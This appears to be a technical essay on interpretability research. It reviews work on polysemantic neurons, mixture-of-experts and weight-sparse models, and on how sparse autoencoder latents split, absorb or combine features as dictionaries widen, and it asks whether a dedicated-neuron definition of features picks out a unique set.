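In a small experiment, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated the number of neurons from the number of weights. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* describes how they trained networks to evaluate logical formulas with eight clauses, treating each clause as a feature. A clause was true if all four of its own inputs were true, and the formula was true if any clause was.

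A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Each neuron was then split in two, with each half given a different part of the inputs, and training continued with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% and the neurons became much more specialized when the split kept the inputs of each clause together, compared with 88.7% accuracy when it divided the inputs at random.

The random split is closer to what the definition requires, because the other split uses the researchers' knowledge of the features. The random split helps because two clauses can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs end up in the same half. The researchers estimate that splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 128. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse, so having more neurons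 was not enough on its own.

Kong and colleagues also tested image classifiers. With a fixed number of image classes, the benefit of splitting shrank as the network got wider. When they increased the number of classes along with the width, the benefit shrank much less. This matches the earlier theory of accidental polysemanticity, in which extra neurons help if the number of features is fixed but not if it grows as fast as the network. These networks were all small, and none was a transformer.

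### Softmax linear units and mixtures of experts

Researchers have also tried to reduce superposition in language models by changing their architecture. An early attempt in 2022 used the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes large activations suppress smaller ones in the same layer. Human raters found more of the neurons interpretable with this change. But in 2023 Gurnee and colleagues argued that superposition is important to the success of language models, and that attempts to remove it therefore probably either hide it or make the models uncompetitive.

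Mixture-of-experts models come closer to using computation only for active neurons. They divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. If one expert in eight is active, the model can have about eight times as many neurons as a dense model that uses a similar amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition.

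Later results support the prediction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that features were more monosemantic in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. This share described the models better than feature sparsity or importance, neither of which produced the abrupt changes seen in ordinary toy models.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses k-sparse probes to compare mixture-of-experts language models with ordinary ones. The difference was largest when the probes used a single neuron. These probes often had near-perfect F1 scores on the experts but did poorly on the ordinary models. The experts' scores also varied less from concept to concept.

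This is some of the best evidence that a network's design matters as well as its size. But a high F1 on a probing dataset doesn't prove that a neuron is dedicated, as the compound words showed. A simpler explanation is that the best neuron might score higher because a mixture-of-experts model has more neurons to choose from for the same amount of computation. The router may also raise the score, because a neuron in an expert that mostly receives code will look selective for code even if it responds to many different things within that code.

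### Networks with few weights

Another approach limits the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the model could not fully replace them.

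Small circuits suggest that fewer neurons take part in each task, but a neuron with one role in a circuit may have other roles on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that weights can likewise contribute differently to many circuits, so it tests whether individual weights have interpretable roles beyond a single task. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had such roles, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

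If these results extend to neurons, a network too small to give a property its own neuron under ordinary training might do so when most of its weights have to be zero. At a given width, the probability Pₙ(f) would then depend heavily on the training method, and the size that counts as "sufficiently large" would differ between methods.

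## What happens to features in wider dictionaries

A larger network learns different things from a smaller one, so a neuron in the larger network may correspond to nothing in the smaller one. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because researchers can keep the same network, widen only the dictionary that describes its activations, and see which latents stay, split or appear.

### A dictionary in place of a larger network

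According to the simulation hypothesis, a small network is a noisy copy of a larger, sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. An SAE is meant to recover the activations of that larger network, with each latent corresponding to one of its neurons. Using an SAE also meets the condition suggested by Lewis's repair of the conditional analysis, because it doesn't change what the network under study has learned.

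Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs after failing to train language models whose neurons each respond to one property. Polysemantic neurons can lower the usual loss for language models, but they don't necessarily lower the squared error that SAEs minimize. In the earlier example with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, the average squared error is 0.5 whether the neuron fires on A alone or on A and B, so mixing features brings no advantage.

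More powerful algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the network.

*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited width would contain an idealized set of features. These "true features" would often come in clusters that point in nearly the same direction. A dictionary with too few latents for a whole cluster would learn broader latents that cover about the same features. If this is right, researchers need not worry much about finding the correct width, because a narrow dictionary describes roughly what a wide one does, in less detail.

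The conjecture closely resembles the dedicated-neuron definition, since in both a feature is whatever gets its own unit when there is enough room. We can adapt the earlier formula by letting Qₙ(f) be the probability, over the SAE's random seeds, that a dictionary of width n has a latent dedicated to f. The counterpart of the strong reading is then that

there is a width N such that Qₙ(f) ≥ 1 − δ for every n ≥ N.

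The conjecture fits this reading better than the weak one, because it treats the broad latents of narrow dictionaries as approximations. But Pₙ(f) describes a training task, whereas Qₙ(f) describes one particular network, which is what someone explaining polysemantic neurons wants to understand. We can also test the conjecture, because if the idealized set is finite, latents should stop splitting at some width and any further latents should go unused.

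### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all trained on the same layer of a one-layer transformer. Their most detailed example is base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters, digits and two other characters. The narrowest dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to be active on every token of such a string. The middle one has three, and the widest has many more.

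The three latents in the middle dictionary together cover roughly what the single latent covered. One responds more to letters within base64 and another responds more to digits. They predict much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent makes the model much less likely to predict another digit. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is rarely followed by another digit. The split therefore reflects a distinction that helps predict the next token.

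The remaining latent was harder to explain. It responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text in ASCII, the standard character code. The clue was a token that decodes to six consecutive spaces. All of this latent's strongest examples contained stretches that decode to ASCII, while none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents did. Nobody had proposed this property in advance, so the case also shows how an SAE can supply candidates that a researcher would not have thought to test.

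Other latents followed the same pattern. In narrow dictionaries, some latents responded to every instance of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. These puzzled Bricken and colleagues, because the model could learn what tends to follow a given token without using its MLP layer. In wider dictionaries, many latents for P in different contexts replaced the single one, each with different effects on the output. One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the".

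One map linked latents for technical writing at one dictionary width to those at the next. Two latents were connected if their activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4 on the tokens where one of them was active. The narrowest dictionary had three latents for technical text, and wider ones distinguished more specific subjects and separated "the" from "a". The map was not a tree, because some latents split at the next width while others merged with latents from a different branch to form a more specific one.

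Merging makes it harder to treat a narrow dictionary as a summary of a wider one. In a tree, each broad latent would be the union of the narrow ones below it, as Norwegian is the union of Bokmål and Nynorsk. But if latents for "the" and "machine learning" combine into one for "the in machine learning", the new latent is the intersection of two broader properties, and it is less clear which level holds the true features.

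Base64 itself would qualify as a feature under the dictionary version of the weak reading, but not under the strong one if its latents keep splitting. The same may be true of "letters in base64", since the number of base64 latents was still rising at the widest dictionary compared.

### Concepts missing from narrow dictionaries

Some latents in wide dictionaries do not seem to come from splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example from Templeton's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In that study, a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent.

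Rarer features get their own latents only in wider dictionaries, which parallels the claim in note 3 that less important features get their own neurons later. An SAE with few latents reduces its reconstruction error most by using them on common or strongly active properties, because a rarely mentioned element contributes little to the average error. The network's activations already contained the element, so the latent was missing because of the dictionary's limits. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature, just as a missing neuron is.

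Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out how much of a wide dictionary is new and how much just divides the features of a narrower one more finely. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304. They also used two existing SAEs for layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

Stitching inserts a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent. They use reconstruction latents, often several at once, to replace the corresponding latents in the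 narrower SAE.

Testing every combination would take too much computation, so a latent counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) with every direction in the narrower SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second GPT-2 dictionary (about 43%) were novel relative to the first. Adding them all to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Between SAEs of equal width, only 6% of latents had no close match, so differences between training runs probably explain only a small part of the 43%.

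One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. The wider SAE's error was also higher on those inputs, but by only 0.29.

Leask and colleagues could move step by step from each dictionary to the next, up to a width of 12,288, by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Adding latents raised the average number active at once, and swapping lowered it. The wider dictionary thus represents much of the same information with more latents in total but fewer active on any given input. Across the series, the width grew 128-fold and the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

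The two names suggest a cleaner division between latents than the results show. Similarity varies continuously, and Shi and colleagues point out that the method imposes a threshold on it. A latent with a similarity of 0.69 counts as novel, but one with 0.71 doesn't. There is still good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, because the gain in reconstruction doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the latents.

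### Breaking an Einstein latent into parts

Leask and colleagues also noticed that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as in the map that Bricken and colleagues drew. They suspected that these reconstruction latents combined broader properties, much as a dictionary could have one latent for "blue square" instead of one for blue and one for square. To test this, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary instead of on the network's activations.

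A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents described 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four meta-latents for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. One of the meta-latents for the Android operating system was for Californian cities.

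To check that these parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

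If "Einstein" is only a combination of broader properties, then widening the dictionary moves us further from the basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They think no single width is likely to give a canonical set, because narrow dictionaries are incomplete and wide ones are not atomic, so they recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

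The evidence against atomic latents is weaker than the evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that a meta-SAE reconstructs weights, and nobody tested whether the network itself represents Einstein by combining these parts.

Bricken and colleagues offer another explanation of why related latents have similar directions. Latents that lead the model to predict similar things should have similar effects on its neurons. Passages about Einstein and passages about another physicist both make words about physics more likely, so the latents for the two physicists should have overlapping directions even if each is a separate unit in the network. On this explanation, a meta-SAE would find a "scientist" component whether or not "Einstein" is atomic.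 The meta-SAE study also covered only two language models, and its dictionaries were all much narrower than the largest in use.

### What the sparsity penalty favours

A latent may split because the network distinguishes two cases or because splitting lowers the SAE's own loss. That loss includes a penalty on the latents' activations, which the network's loss does not.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, analyse the simplest example. Two on-off features, A and B, are active with probabilities p(A) and p(B), and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever are active. An SAE with one latent for each has on average p(A) + p(B) active latents. Now add a latent for "A and B" and let the other two respond only when their feature is active alone. The reconstruction is exactly as good, but the average number of active latents falls to

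p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B).

Giving the combination of features A and B its own latent reduces the number of active latents whenever A and B occur together, even if they are independent and the network processes them separately. Most SAEs penalize the sum of activations instead of the number of active latents, but the result is similar. If the two features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for representing them separately is 1 + 1 = 2. Their sum has length √2, so the penalty for a single combined latent is only about 1.41.

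Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing dictionaries by description length instead, the number of bits needed to state which latents are active and how strongly. Extra latents then have a drawback, because picking out one latent from a longer list takes more bits. Suppose A and B are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs. By our calculation from their formula, stating which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per input without the extra latent and 0.95 with it, so the split makes the description slightly longer. If A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, the split shortens it to 0.86 bits.

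Researchers compared the description lengths of SAEs that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. An intermediate dictionary, whose latents looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description. Someone who assumed that the widest dictionary came closest to the true features would have concluded that the images consist of whole digits.

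Shi and colleagues describe an even starker case from Makelov and colleagues (2025). The data came from two round clusters of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were two features to find. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so memorizing a small sample cannot explain the result. The loss favoured hundreds of distinctions that the data-generating process did not contain.

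Narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together. Shi and colleagues review work that calls this hedging. A broad latent in a narrow dictionary may therefore also be a product of the SAE, so we can't find the true features just by widening the dictionary until right before its latents begin to split.

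### Absorption

Feature splitting would be less of a problem if the general latent remained alongside the specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that the general latent may remain but fail to activate on some of the words it appears to cover. In an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". Another latent activates on "short", and its direction includes a component for "starts with S".

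Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general latent's role. To confirm it, they asked the model to name the first letter of a word, removed individual latents, and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter over the others. On "short", removing the specific latent reduced this preference far more than removing any other latent. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" component had been taken out of its direction.

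The cause is easiest to see in their toy model, where the researchers know the true features. The model has four features with directions at right angles. When the features are active independently, an SAE with four latents recovers them perfectly. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 then switches off whenever feature 1 is present, and the latent for feature 1 represents the sum of both features.

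Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%. With a separate latent for each, the average penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the general latent is active on the 20% of inputs where feature 0 occurs alone, and the specific latent is active on 5% with strength √2, so the average penalty is 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption lowers the loss.

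Absorption violates the sensitivity requirement for a dedicated unit. The "starts with S" latent is still selective, since the words that activate it start with S, but it misses more words that start with S as more specific latents activate instead. If this continues as dictionaries get wider, "starts with S" will eventually fail any fixed sensitivity threshold, even though the network uses that property and a simple probe can read it.

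Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 35% of the words whose first letter the probe identified. But the tests on language models covered only first letters, and the measure uses thresholds that the researchers set by hand. The measure counts a case only if one latent clearly dominates, so Chanin and colleagues think it probably understates the true rate.

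Another split did no such damage. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L. A probe using both latents was much better at recognizing words that start with L than a probe using only one. A researcher who wants the general property can combine these two latents, but to recover "starts with S" after absorption, they would have to find every specific latent that had taken over part of it.

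### Why hierarchies split

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting and absorption are unavoidable whenever one property implies another. A dictionary that minimizes the usual loss can't contain a latent that is active only when some other latent is active, unless the two have identical directions. It may have latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds, but it can't have both a "dog" latent that responds to every dog and a "labrador" latent that responds to every labrador.

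A short calculation shows why. Let the dog latent have activation z₁ and direction d₁, and let the labrador latent have activation z₂ and direction d₂, where both directions have length 1 and θ is the angle between them. Since the dog latent is active on every labrador, we can lower its activation by a small amount εz₂ without making it negative. To compensate, we add εd₁ to the labrador direction. The reconstruction doesn't change, because

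(z₁ − εz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + εd₁) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂.

The new labrador direction no longer has length 1. Rescaling it raises the labrador activation by about εz₂ cos θ, so the sum of the two activations changes by

−ε(1 − cos θ)z₂.

This is negative unless θ is zero, so the penalty falls each time we take the step, until the dog latent stops firing on at least some labradors. If it stops firing on all of them, it has become a latent for "dogs other than labradors". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

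The optimal dictionary would break up the hierarchy however the network represents dogs, even if one neuron responded to all dogs and another to labradors. Dorrell writes that feature splitting is therefore probably not evidence that networks fail to encode hierarchies.

Dorrell tested a more general version of this condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, no pair violated it on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Some pairs did violate it on French and German text and on code, so not every set of latents satisfies the condition.

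The theory also bears on the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, because it describes an optimal dictionary of unlimited width. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent in the direction of the activation vector could reconstruct it equally well for a smaller penalty, since a straight line is the shortest path between two points. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary can replace every such combination with a single latent, so that no input needs more than one.

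In this limit, inputs share a latent only if their activation vectors lie in exactly the same direction from the SAE's bias. Inputs close enough to the bias need no latent, and the weight of the penalty determines how close they must be. Splitting therefore stops at some width for a finite dataset, as we would expect from the conjecture, but the final set of latents is little more than a list of the directions in the training data. It depends on which inputs the researchers sampled and how heavily they penalized activity.

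This is a serious objection to the conjecture as worded, but it doesn't show that dictionaries in use are close to the limit. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, about 61,000 per latent in their widest dictionary. The theory also concerns the best possible activations, whereas an SAE must compute them with a simple encoder. Each latent switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it can't isolate an activation vector that lies in the middle of many others.

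Measurements of trained SAEs give another reason for doubt. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues report, fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different widths leave unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The curve gives about 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million, and levels off at 18.6%. The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation and may reflect how people train SAEs more than the network itself. But if it is real, ordinary SAEs of any width would miss part of the activations, in addition to splitting what they capture.

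### Splits that the network uses

Splits are not necessarily artefacts. Bricken and colleagues argue that finer latents differ in what they lead the model to predict. Their narrowest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A finer latent for "the" in machine learning boosts "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra boosts "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory boosts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

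These predictions are independent evidence because the SAE is not trained on the model's output. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, but the researchers could not interpret most of the others. The real model's latents therefore reflect something the model learned, as well as patterns in the text.

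The different predictions show that the model uses the distinction between subjects, but they don't show that "the in machine learning" is a single unit. It could instead be a combination of the kind that the sparsity penalty favours. In a one-layer transformer, a latent's effects on the output are approximately additive, so if the model had one direction for "the" in technical writing and another for machine learning, a latent for their sum would also make "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

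A better test is to change the SAE's loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the network's predictions instead of its activations. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, ran the remaining layers, and penalized any difference from the original output. If a feature splits only because this helps reconstruct activations that later layers ignore, this training should remove the reason to split.

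The table compares three SAEs for the same layer. All three worsen the model's predictions by a similar amount. Each began with 46,080 latents, some of which stopped responding to anything during training.

| What the SAE preserves | Latents active per token | Latents still in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
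| The output and later layers' activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained to preserve the network's output need fewer latents than ordinary SAEs, and their directions are less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token of a passage. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and the later activations used two latents for it.

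Some splitting therefore comes from structure in the activations that the network hardly uses. But thousands of latents remain even when SAEs are trained on the output alone, and the sparsity penalty still creates an incentive to combine or split useful features. With this training, the reconstruction can also produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, which is why Braun and colleagues added the version that preserves those layers' activations.

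Experiments on the latents involved can test whether a particular split matters to the network. Shi and colleagues review another result, in which Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 Small split a simple property, which of two positions a name occupied in a sentence, across at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles.

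### Widening a dictionary and widening a network

Latents resemble dedicated neurons, but widening a dictionary and widening a network have almost nothing in common except that the number of units grows. Feature splitting is therefore weak evidence about the definition. Base64 could lose its latent in a wider dictionary and still keep its neuron in a wider network.

| | Widening a dictionary | Widening a network |
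|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The SAE's weights | All the network's weights |
| Loss | Usually reconstruction error plus a penalty on activations | For a language model, errors in predicting the next token |
| What stays fixed | The network and its activations | The task and the rest of the training setup |
| What favours narrower units | Better reconstruction or a smaller penalty, even if predictions stay the same | Better predictions |
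| Properties that can gain a unit | Those reflected in the small network's activations | Also those that the small network never learned |

The Norwegian example shows how a property can lose its latent but keep its neuron. Suppose a network has three dedicated neurons, for Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and each has an activation of 1 when it is active. An SAE could copy them with three latents, at a penalty of 2 for each Norwegian token. It could also use two latents, one for "Norwegian and Bokmål" and one for "Norwegian and Nynorsk". These reconstruct the activations equally well, but only one is active on each token, with strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors dropping the latent for Norwegian in general. If every larger network also had the Norwegian neuron, Norwegian would count as a feature under the strong reading but not under its dictionary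 version.

A feature can also pass the dictionary version of the strong reading but fail the original. Suppose a small network recognizes Norwegian but has never learned to tell the two standards apart, so both produce activation vectors in the same direction. Its dictionary will then have a single Norwegian latent at every width. Larger networks, however, may learn the distinction and replace the Norwegian neuron with two narrower ones.

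A split in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence about whether a property would keep its own neuron in larger networks. It can show that the existing network's activations differ within a category, for example between base64 that encodes text and base64 that doesn't, and researchers can follow this up by intervening on the separate latents. A novel latent, such as one for a chemical element, is more useful for applying the definition because it gives researchers a candidate feature that the small network already represents. They can then look for a matching neuron in larger networks.

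Researchers could also measure how often dictionaries split properties that do have dedicated neurons. They could start with the JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, training dictionaries of increasing width on its layer and checking whether any of them keeps a latent for JavaScript as a whole. If narrower latents replace that one while the neuron still responds to all JavaScript, the split must come from the dictionary's loss, since the network already has a single unit for the property.

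## Whether the definition picks out one set of features

Elhage and colleagues wanted "cat" and "car" to count as features and "cat plus car" to count as a mixture of the two. The weak reading doesn't guarantee this. The earlier model has one on-off neuron and four features, A to D. If these instead make up 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the inputs, the loss is lowest when the neuron separates B and C from A and D, because that divides the inputs as evenly as possible. The average loss is then 0.631, compared with 0.647 for the next-best division. If firing is penalized even slightly, the best neuron fires on B and C, the rarer pair. If training finds this solution for nearly every seed, "B or C" counts as a feature under the weak reading, although it is an arbitrary mixture.

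In larger networks, B and C may each get their own neuron. If this happens reliably at every width above some N, the mixture fails the strong reading and its parts pass, as Elhage and colleagues wanted. But Norwegian fails the strong reading too, because two other neurons also replace its neuron. Most people would call "cat or car" a mixture and Norwegian a category, but the definition doesn't distinguish them.

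### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues require a canonical set of units to be unique, complete and atomic. A set of features could meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others, so we need to check each separately.

Once we fix the training setup, the thresholds and the accepted failure rate, the dedicated-neuron definition picks out exactly one set of properties, because every property either satisfies it or doesn't. But a researcher who requires 80% selectivity will get a different set from one who requires 90%. Each set will also contain huge numbers of near copies, such as Arabic script with a few tokens left out. A more useful requirement than uniqueness is that the set stays roughly the same when we vary such choices, if we count near copies as one feature.

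A set of features is complete if it covers everything the network represents, and atomic if no member is built from other members. These requirements conflict when neurons split, because a general property such as Norwegian may be needed for completeness but is the union of two narrower ones.

### The splitting dilemma

To give an argument of our own, suppose that a property splits in two when networks become ten times wider, and that each part splits in two again with every further tenfold increase. After three rounds, the weak reading gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 features. Any input with the original property has four of these features at once, one from each level. The narrowest determines the other three, so the set is complete but far from atomic.

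On the strong reading, the result depends on whether the splitting ever stops. If it stops after three rounds, only the eight narrowest properties count as features. If it never stops, no property in the family keeps its neuron at every larger width, so the definition implies that the family contains no features, even though every network in the series would have neurons for some part of it.

| What happens as networks grow | Weak reading | Strong reading |
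|---|---|---|
| General neurons stay alongside specific ones | All levels count | All levels count |
| General neurons disappear, and splitting stops | All levels count | Only the narrowest level counts |
| General neurons disappear, and splitting never stops | All levels count | Nothing in the family counts |

Splitting may never stop if the training data grow with the network and keep adding new distinctions. Whether Bokmål is a feature would then depend on what happens in networks of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, which seems to have little to do with what any existing network represents.

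The dilemma disappears if general neurons remain alongside the specific ones, although the features still overlap. Existing experiments on neurons don't show how often this happens.

### Coloured shapes

Competing sets of features can also arise without splitting. Leask and colleagues consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. One dictionary could have six units, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two active units. Another could have nine units, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe the same square with one active unit.

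Which set a wide network would use depends on whether the number of units or their activity is limited. If units are scarce, six units for separate values are better than nine for combinations, and the difference grows quickly with more attributes. Five attributes with ten possible values each need 50 units for separate values but 100,000 for combinations. If activity is penalized, as it usually is in SAEs, the nine units are better because only one is active at a time.

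An ordinary language model's loss includes neither penalty. It depends on how well the model predicts, and so on how later layers use colour and shape. If colour and shape make separate contributions to the output that add up, the six units are enough. But a table of nine numbers formed by adding a colour number to a shape number has only five degrees of freedom, so a linear readout of the six units can't produce every possible table. If blue squares have a special name unrelated to the names of other blue things or other squares, the readout can't produce it, and a neuron for blue squares would improve the predictions.

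When the contributions do add up, both codes can reach the same loss, and which one the network learns may depend on the optimizer and the random seed. In that case, neither set would appear reliably, and none of the 15 properties would count as a feature. If training penalized only active neurons, it would favour the nine combinations. The definition therefore gives different features for the same colours and shapes, depending on the task and the architecture.

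Asking which set is atomic doesn't settle the choice either, because the answer depends on how we build features. If we build them by adding directions, the six colors and shapes are the atoms, and "blue square" is "blue" plus "square". If we build them by grouping inputs into classes, the nine colored shapes are the atoms because they are the smallest classes, and "blue" is the group of blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles.

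### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Interpretability researchers have debated a harder case, in which a network uses two sets of features at once. Suppose a language model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, and all these directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. The same subspace has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Later computations that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while those that depend only on whether something is large read the size direction.

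We can write the part of the activation vector in this subspace, a, in two ways:

a = (the sum, over the animals, of each animal's strength times its direction)

a = (the sum, over the attributes, of each attribute's strength times its direction)

A dictionary that included both sets at full strength would produce 2a. We could halve all the strengths, but then the units would no longer have the values that later computations use. When a later layer read the elephant direction, half of the signal would come from the elephant unit and half from the attribute units. A diagram of the network would therefore connect every lookup of a fact about elephants to all 50 attributes.

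In this example, the network represents an elephant only as a combination of attributes, so it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. One objection is therefore that only the attributes are basic, and they are enough to describe what the activations can express. But describing a fact about elephants in terms of attributes takes 50 inputs instead of one, so using the attributes alone would make part of the network's computation much harder to understand.

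The dedicated-neuron definition handles this case better than a dictionary does. A large network could have 1,050 neurons, one for each animal and attribute, and their activations need not add up to the smaller network's activation vector. All 1,050 properties could then count as features. However, they would not be atomic, and they would not fit the simulation hypothesis. That hypothesis treats the small network's activation vector as the sum of the larger network's features, each multiplied by its direction, and with all 1,050 features the sum would count every animal twice.

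### Angles and weekdays

Other properties vary continuously, so there is no natural number of features to find. Curve detectors, Elhage and colleagues' main example, respond to one such property, the orientation of a curve. Suppose that eight neurons cover all orientations evenly, each active over 45 degrees, and that all orientations are equally common. If a larger network uses nine neurons instead, each covers 40 degrees. Even if one of the new ranges lies entirely inside an old one, the new neuron is active on only 89% of the curves in the old range. With a sensitivity threshold of 90%, none of the eight original properties still has a dedicated neuron.

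The positions of the eight ranges may also vary with the random seed, if nothing favours one starting angle over another. A neuron matches a given 45-degree range with at least 90% selectivity and sensitivity only if it is within 4.5 degrees of the right position. This would happen in only 20% of networks, so no such range would pass even the weak reading. In real images, the pixel grid or the frequency of horizontal and vertical edges might fix the positions, but the definition's best example would then depend on those details.

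Days of the week have a more natural stopping point, since a network needs at most seven neurons to tell them apart, but it may not represent them as seven separate features. Engels and colleagues (2025), as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found days and months arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. If a network calculates with a position on a circle, it needs two coordinates, but any rotated pair of axes would work equally well, so neither coordinate is a feature in its own right.

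The circles alone don't show whether the months are twelve one-dimensional features or one two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. GPT-2 Small had clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody tested whether it used the circles.

Dictionaries can divide such families in several ways. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues also describe, individual latents covered small parts of a curved family. Allowing more latents kept improving the reconstruction, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the family occupied. When the family was calendar years, most of the dictionaries they tested had some latents for decades and others for the last digit, which divided the same sequence in two overlapping ways.

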